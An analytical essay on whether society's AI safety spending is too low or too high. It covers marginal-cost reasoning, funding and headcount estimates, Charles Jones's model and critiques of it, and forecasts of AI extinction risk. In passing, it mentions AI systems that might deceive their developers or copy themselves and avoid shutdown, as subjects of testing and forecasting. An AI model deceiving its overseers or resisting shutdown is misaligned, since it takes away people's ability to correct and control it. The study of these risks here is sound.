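# Is AI safety effort already near or above the social optimum?

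## What does it mean for AI safety effort to be too low or too high?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Companies, charities and governments fund this work, but people disagree about how much of it society should fund. Many economists and safety researchers think society funds far too little, because the harm could include human extinction. A smaller number of critics think the present amount is about right or already too much.

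In economics, the social optimum of an activity is the level at which one more unit would cost society exactly as much as it benefits society. The activity here is safety effort, meaning all the resources people use to lower the risk of serious harm from AI.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose each additional $100 million of safety spending avoids half as much expected harm as the previous $100 million.

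| Total spending | Harm avoided by the latest $100 million | Part of that harm that would have fallen on a firm bearing one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $800 million | $200 million |
| $200 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| $300 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| $400 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $12.5 million |

Society should stop at $400 million, where the last $100 million spent prevents exactly $100 million of harm. Let p(s) be the probability of a catastrophe when society spends s dollars on safety, and let D be the damage in dollars. Society wants to minimize s + p(s)·D. This sum is smallest where −p′(s)·D = 1, meaning that one more dollar of spending lowers the expected damage by one dollar.

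At $500 million, the program as a whole avoids $1.55 billion of harm, about three times its cost, but the last $100 million avoided only $50 million of harm. A field can therefore be worth far more than it costs and still be too big. People often overlook this in public debate. Showing that an AI catastrophe would be terrible establishes that D is large, but not how much another dollar lowers the odds, which is p′.

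In the example, undershooting the optimum also loses more than overshooting it. Stopping at $100 million, three steps short of the optimum, forgoes $400 million of net benefit, while going three steps past it, to $700 million, loses about $210 million. If nobody knows the true schedule, this asymmetry is a reason to err on the high side, provided the extra spending does no damage of its own.

### Why theory predicts too little

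The right-hand column of the table shows what goes wrong when a firm decides for itself. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm stops at $200 million, half the optimum, because spending another $100 million would spare it only $50 million of harm. The other three quarters is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm making the decision. With AI, the firm's own share could be far smaller than a quarter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The harm to everyone else could be larger than the investment its shareholders would lose.

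Knowledge about safety has a related problem. If one laboratory works out how to detect that a model is lying and publishes the method, every other laboratory can use it without limiting the inventor's own use, and the inventor can't easily charge them. Economists call such knowledge a public good. If four equal firms each get a quarter of the benefit, the same column of the table applies to them, but each would also prefer that one of the other three pay for the research.

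Racing can also keep safety effort below the level that laboratories would jointly prefer. Suppose two evenly matched laboratories expect to split profits of 100. A pause by either one makes the world safer, which is worth 10 to each of them, and costs the one that pauses 5. A laboratory that pauses alone also loses 20 in profits to its rival. Both laboratories would prefer a joint pause, which leaves each with 65, to no pause, which leaves each with 50. But each does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 65 if the rival pauses, and 50 instead of 35 if the rival continues.

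Real laboratories face something like this pressure, though it doesn't fully determine what they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a month later the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei also asked for legislation to control the pace of development, as one would expect from the head of a firm that dislikes the competitive pressure it is under.

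### Why theory cannot settle the level

This concerns the gap between the safety effort a self-interested firm would choose and the level that would be best for society. It doesn't establish what that level is or whether society as a whole has reached it.

If every harm figure in the table were ten times smaller, the first $100 million would avoid only $80 million of harm. The optimum would then be to spend nothing, even though the externality, the public good and the race would all still be there. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used estimates in a calculation of this kind and found an optimum far above present spending, but the reliability of his result depends on those estimates. Spending can also be too high because donors pay for safety as well as firms. With the table's original figures, if firms stop at $200 million and donors who care about humanity add $300 million, the total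 exceeds the optimum by $100 million.

Side effects can also move the optimum. Suppose that every $100 million of safety work also does $150 million of expected damage, because some of the research makes AI systems more capable or because developers who feel safer take bigger risks. Each step then costs society $250 million in total. The first step still brings a net benefit of $550 million and the second $150 million, but the third loses $50 million, so society should stop at $200 million of safety work, the same amount the selfish firm chose. Delay creates an externality in the opposite direction, because developers capture only part of the value of a useful AI system. When they postpone one, much of the loss falls on the patients and customers who would have used it.

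### Research, safeguards and delay

AI safety effort covers three activities with very different costs. Safety research produces knowledge about how to make AI systems safe. Safeguards are the tests, filters, monitoring, security measures and legal duties that apply to particular systems. Delay means slowing or postponing the development or release of AI systems to lower risk.

Society can have too little of one kind of safety effort and too much of another, so judging the total as too high or too low doesn't show which kinds to change. A country might make every new AI system, including translation software and diagnostic tools, wait six months before release, while funding almost no research on how to test systems for deception. If the sixth month of waiting avoids $1 billion of expected harm but forgoes $3 billion of benefits, and a $100 million research program would avoid $800 million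 of harm, the country should shorten the delay and fund the research.

Research, safeguards and delay also affect each other. Research can make safeguards cheaper, and a delay is worth more if people use it to learn something. Anthropic combined its postponement in November with moving staff to alignment work (getting a system to act as its developers intend) and setting up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. But an objection to one activity need not apply to the others. If safety research speeds up AI, that counts against the research but not against a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen.

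### How much effort there is now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides the most detailed headcount. McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent workers were in technical safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. For each organization he could find, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He counted only 85 of the technical workers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but acknowledges that many other employees there may work on safety some of the time. The count also misses academics who do safety research without calling it that, and it probably includes too many people at broad institutes where only part of the staff studies advanced AI.

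Broader definitions of safety work produce higher staff counts. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched public profiles, company websites and news articles for a Bloomberg columnist and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. According to the column, which Mint carried in March 2026 as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the search included people working on security and the protection of users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts. Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic, where McAleese had counted 40. Three of the laboratories called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. These counts also go out of date quickly. By the end of November, Mathur reports, Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects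 and was moving more than 100 others, which could roughly double its March figure.

Published papers show faster growth. A language model classified every paper at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, using titles and abstracts. It labeled 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety research, or nine papers. At the 2026 ICLR and ICML conferences, the share was 8.3%, or 999 papers. The count excludes reports, preprints, rejected papers and internal company work. Which papers should count as safety research is also debatable. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 1,412 concern three topics with obvious commercial uses: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, and robustness against hostile inputs. Excluding these papers, on the grounds that the industry would have done the work anyway, lowers safety's share over the whole period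 from 4.2% to 1.6%.

The papers also show that headcounts based on lists of safety organizations miss the researchers behind most of the growth. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder, though the matching misses some links.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classed 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 as safety research, using a broader definition that goes beyond existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The conference count for 2019 to 2021 was 0.6%. The two figures come from different collections of papers, so the definition can't explain the whole eightfold difference, but it clearly explains much of it.

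Grants have grown quickly as well. Estimates of all spending on AI safety stood at about $9 million in 2017. By the middle of 2026 the main funders looked like this:

| Funder | Giving in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | On course to more than double its 2025 level | The largest funder; it does not publish every grant |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million | $177 million in the first half of the year, doubled; mostly other donors' money that it directs |
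| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million so far | Its AI program also covers biosecurity and effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | May include its other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Mostly AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million | First round only; shares donors with other funds |

The dollar figures add up to a little over $600 million before counting Coefficient Giving, but this total is unreliable. It counts some money twice as it passes from one funder to another, and it includes projected funding and spending on things that few people would call AI safety.

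Grant totals also exclude what the laboratories spend themselves, which could be the larger amount. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, breaks down the company's use of computing power. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one July week went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers this figure conservative and an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

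The 6% can't be converted precisely into dollars because press accounts of the prospectus don't give Anthropic's spending on computing for research and development. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of running Claude for customers. If half of that went to research and development, and if the July week was typical, Anthropic's safety work used about $270 million of computing in six months. That would be more than Longview directed in the same period, even without counting salaries.

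Safeguards can be even more expensive. In August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Headcounts, safety's share of published papers and lists of grants don't include that expense. The losses from delay are even harder to see, because they consist of things that didn't happen.

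The total depends heavily on what is counted. The field is about 1,100 people if only specialists at dedicated organizations are included. Adding the cost of the laboratories' computing, monitoring and postponed models could plausibly bring the total to billions of dollars a year. People who call the effort tiny usually have research in mind, and those who call it excessive are often thinking of safeguards or delay, so both can be right. No total shows what the next dollar would achieve, which is what matters under the marginal rule.

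### The case against more effort

People who believe that safety effort has already reached or passed the optimum rely on one or more of these arguments:

1. The usual estimates of catastrophic risk are inflated, so a dollar of safety effort avoids less harm than its advocates suppose.
2. Safety work that comes years before the dangerous systems exist is likely to miss its target, and the same money would achieve more later.
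3. Some safety research makes AI systems more capable and so brings the dangerous ones closer.
4. Developers with better safety methods respond by building and releasing riskier systems.
5. Delaying advanced AI costs lives and prosperity, because its benefits arrive later as well.
6. Today's safety rules and safeguards cost companies and users more than the harm they prevent.
7. Companies that need trustworthy products, and donors who expect to give far more in the coming years, already supply enough.

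## How do economists arrive at a large spending gap?

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) gives one of the few explicit estimates of the optimum. It starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount per death avoided that governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within the next two decades, Americans should be willing to give up around 5% of GDP a year to eliminate that risk.

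Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid it. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison uses a broad idea of spending, since most of that 4% was output people gave up. Jones doesn't divide his total among research, safeguards and delay, so a large optimum in his sense isn't necessarily a large research budget.

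How much people would pay to remove a risk also differs from how much they should spend on it, because the spending might not work. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the low probabilities that the AI scientist Yann LeCun gives. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But they compare a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain, so their 10% is the price people would pay for complete safety, which nobody can currently buy. Jones also asks how much risk the money would remove.

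### Jones's model

Jones takes it as given that someone will develop advanced AI (a 2024 paper of his asked whether anyone should). People live through a period of T years, with the danger at the end of it. They have income y, spend x on safety and consume the rest. They choose x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u is the satisfaction they get from consumption during the period, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction if they spend x. V is the value of their remaining life if they survive, and β discounts that value because it comes later.

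The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He then varies all the uncertain inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
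|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety effort (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

By the marginal rule, the last dollar spent on safety should give up exactly as much satisfaction as it gains:

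u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

where c is consumption, y − x. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c turns it into a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The left side is the share of income spent on safety (s) divided by the share that people consume. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%), δ is the risk, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η and 1% for δ, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

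The full model gives much larger numbers. At the baseline values, the optimum is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
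| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation of equal size also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs from the ranges in the first table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs.

These results have barely changed between versions. Jones's January 2025 draft already had the 15.8% figure, and in it he called the 1.8% figure "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal". The abstract of his chapter in the 2025 book *The Economics of Transformative AI* still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justifiable in most cases, but it puts the danger in the next "decade or two", where the working paper said "the next decade". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, gave the average as slightly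 more than 8% and put 1% of American GDP at over $310 billion a year.

### When the optimum is zero

In 33.1% of the same simulations, the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones's supporters quote the 8.1% average, which combines these zeros with some very large numbers, but sceptics could quote the 33.1% just as fairly. Only 1.8% of the runs give an optimum above zero but below 1% of GDP. The optimum in the model is therefore nearly always either nothing or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and hardly ever close to what society spends now.

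Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar isn't worth it. At x = 0 the risk falls at the rate α·φ·δ₀, so the condition is

α·φ·δ₀·β·V / u′(y) < 1

Jones's calibration makes α approximately ξ·T. The rest of the left side, φ·δ₀·β·V / u′(y), is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. The condition for spending nothing is then

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

After adjusting for discounting and ten years of aging, Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. He assumes that half of a 1% risk can be removed, so willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the period (10 years) makes the left side 3. It falls below 1 if the risk is less than a third as large, so the break-even risk is roughly 0.3% over the decade. (Using the exact value of α instead of the approximation gives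 0.24%.) Jones points out that someone who accepts the rest of his baseline but thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand should want to spend nothing. The same follows if the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of what he assumes.

### The baseline costs more than it buys

A more basic problem with the 15.8% is that people would pay four times what the safety is worth to them. Over ten years, 15.8% of $85,000 a year comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The $134,000 is also more than the $100,000 that Jones calculates it would be worth to remove the whole 1% risk.

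The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures safety spending against income over the ten-year period, as he explains in a footnote on α, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Each life therefore counts for ten times too much relative to the money spent saving it.

If both are measured over single years, T drops out of the zero-spending condition, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so optimal spending is zero. The break-even risk rises tenfold, to about 3% over the decade. By a rough recalculation, optimal spending would also be zero in more than four-fifths of Jones's simulations.

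The correction doesn't eliminate the gap for everyone. In the model, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten, so the published 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and people who trust those answers can still use the model to justify enormous spending. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in the last row of his results, also brings the corrected optimum at a 1% risk back up to about 5% of GDP. The correction mainly undermines his claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify large spending on purely selfish grounds.

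A result from information security provides another check on the size of the answer. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Jones's risk function has this property too. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, the expected removable loss is $50,000 per person, and 37% of that is $18,500. Spread over ten years, this limits optimal spending to 2.2% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is. An optimum of 1% of GDP is possible at this level of risk, but only if spending a year's GDP would remove about nine-tenths of the removable risk instead of half.

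### What other economists dispute

Two economists who commented on the paper question each of the three factors, though they don't mention the units. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly more, hard to dispute. Her doubts are about the $10 million value of life. Governments use that figure for car and airplane safety, where the risk is that some people die. Applying it to extinction assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and she looks for evidence of what societies pay to avoid extinction.

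Chevalier's test case is asteroid defense. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, and has roughly halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country. Over ten years, that lowers the probability by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people at risk, the spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure for someone ten years from now. This could mean that people care less about extinction than the standard method implies. It could also mean that they find tiny probabilities hard to understand and so spend too little on asteroids as well, a possibility Chevalier acknowledges. We can't tell which is true from what governments spend, so I'm wary of treating $0.75 million as the correct value of a life.

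Chevalier also doubts that one country's spending would be as effective as the model assumes. If the United States pays for research, other countries can use the results for free. If it restrains its own developers, other countries might take more risk to catch up and cancel part of the benefit.

In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (dated 2023, apparently a misprint for 2025), Lashkari puts two question marks over the 0.01 that Jones uses as a low value for effectiveness. He points out that with Covid the deaths and the costs of avoiding them were clear, while with AI it's less clear what the investment would be. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast it develops, so safety spending and the pace of AI may not be separate choices. He also lists several biases that could affect the surveys behind the risk figure. For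 scale, he puts all AI investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP, the same share Jones considers a reasonable minimum for safety.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than people, with goals they didn't intend) would harm humans. Its incentives might lead it to help them instead. In Jones's model, this would mean a lower δ₀.

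### Does a small budget pay?

AI safety spending is perhaps a few billion dollars a year, so whether the next billion is worth spending is a more practical question than whether to spend 15.8% of GDP. Jones's risk function is poorly suited to judging the next billion. He sets the curve by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve. The shape he chose then makes the first dollar only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar of that $31 trillion.

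Real opportunities probably vary much more than this. Suppose the first $10 billion pays for the most obvious tests and the most promising research, and removes 1% of the removable risk. Spending a year's GDP could still remove only half of that risk, as in Jones's baseline, because the later trillions would achieve so little. The optimum would then be well above zero but far below 1% of GDP, a result that Jones's curve almost never produces. The cases where he finds an optimum of zero are therefore weak evidence against a small budget.

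A simpler test doesn't require a curve. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $1 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than $1 billion divided by $3,400 trillion, or about 0.00003 percentage points. How hard that is to achieve depends on the size of the risk.

| Total extinction risk | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
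|---|---|
| 5% | 1 part in 170,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 34,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 3,400 |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 340 |

The imaginary $10 billion program would pass the test easily. It would remove half of a 1% risk, lowering the probability by 0.0005 points per billion, 17 times what the test requires. But Jones's own baseline fails. In his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is only 0.000008 points per billion on average and about 0.000011 for the first billion.

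There is no direct evidence, from Jones or elsewhere, that safety spending achieves even 0.00003 points per billion. Jones writes that his low value for effectiveness "seems plausible", and his range of 0 to 99% for what a year's GDP would achieve reflects how little anyone knows. Asteroid defense is easier to judge, because NASA could hit a harmless asteroid in 2022 and measure how far its path moved. AI researchers can show that a new method catches more deceptive answers in a test, but to estimate how much it changes the probability of extinction, they have to guess how often the method will matter and whether someone else would have found it anyway. A change of 0.00003 points is small enough that it's easy to believe a program achieves it, but too small to distinguish from zero, or from a slight increase if the research has harmful side effects.

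Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, acknowledges that the simple calculation from the value of life is incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be, but he still says $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. To justify that, the $1 trillion spent over ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. That may be achievable, but his baseline curve predicts a reduction of only about 0.011 points, so his claim requires a more optimistic view of effectiveness than the one in his own paper.

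### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Other advocates of more spending start with particular programs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use to measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They want an argument that works even for people who give no weight to future generations. They point out that a government that fully counted the loss of all future people would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

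The economists define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, and about a 1% chance that an average American dies in such a catastrophe within ten years.

Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount at 7% a year, the highest rate they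 found in official guidance. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are alive today, so the benefits exceed the costs even if only those people are counted. If the risk falls by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and they value a life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

This avoids Jones's trouble with units, and most of the assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the conclusion. The exception is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment about effectiveness, much like Jones's ξ. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defense would take more space than they have.

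The judgment is also about the whole package, of which AI is a small part. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemize, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic measures separately by pointing out that something as bad as Covid-19 has happened about once a century and that Covid cost the United States around $16 trillion, but AI has no such record. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even someone who doubts Ord's 10% might accept a reduction that small. But this would justify the $10 billion as a whole, and the last billion could still be a waste.

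Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is also much smaller than Jones's. They propose $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year, while Jones's 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Grants for 2026 already come to very roughly $600 million, not counting the largest funder. Shulman and Thornley were proposing government money and didn't claim that $10 billion was the optimum. Still, someone could accept their whole argument and believe that AI safety needs about twice its present grants, or even no more than it has now.

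## Are the risk estimates inflated?

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving a personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Four years earlier, a group of forecasters with strong records had put the chance by 2100 at 0.38%. Jones's optimum and the test for a small budget both depend on this number, so anyone who thinks the usual figures are too high can argue against a large safety budget on that basis.

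### The 2022 tournament

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

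Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons and paid for accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and earn more the closer they come. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

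| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is 3%, eight times the superforecasters'. That is still well below the 10% from Toby Ord that Shulman and Thornley used, although Ord's estimate includes outcomes other than extinction and covers 20 more years.

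Some evidence favors the superforecasters' estimates. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that was only five people. The experts were also an unusual group. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists (members of a movement to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI), compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been those most willing to take strange possibilities seriously.

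However, reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what people think rather than knowing what AI will do. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit from anyone. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An institute employee said in reply to comments that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among the participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That's plausible, but he had not measured how much weaker it would be.

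### Why the two camps did not converge

Participants in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' (2025) *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* had four months of discussion and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, particularly on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern is some evidence of inflation, but it would also appear if AI were going to be much more dangerous in 2060 than in 2024.

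In April and May 2023 the institute then brought together a smaller group of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate did not cause all of this movement, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

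Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how much would follow from that. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

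The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. It's hard to see what observation would show which starting point is better. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between them.

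The sceptics still took the risk seriously. They put the chance of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. This shows that they thought AI was the best use of money among those risks, but not that they thought society should spend more on existential risks overall, because the question didn't let them keep the $10,000 for something else.

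### Surveys of AI researchers

Most people who quote a 5% or 10% risk are relying on surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. One version of the question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

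AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few more of them had chosen 5%.

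A more serious problem is that respondents give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. In the 2023 edition, AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The answers about timing are even stranger. In the latest edition, researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, it was 2098.

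Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. This could bias the risk estimates in either direction. They would be too high, for example, if worried people were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and Portfolio notes that they probably underrepresent staff at the leading AI companies, because those staff now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, argues that critics underestimate the method because they misunderstand it. Still, self-selection can matter a great deal. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question, the median answer before the event was around 50%.

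People also often misquote the survey figure as the risk of extinction. The figure includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so multiplying it by $10 million for every American overstates the loss. The figure also has no time limit, so someone who gives 10% might be thinking of the next 20 years or the next 500.

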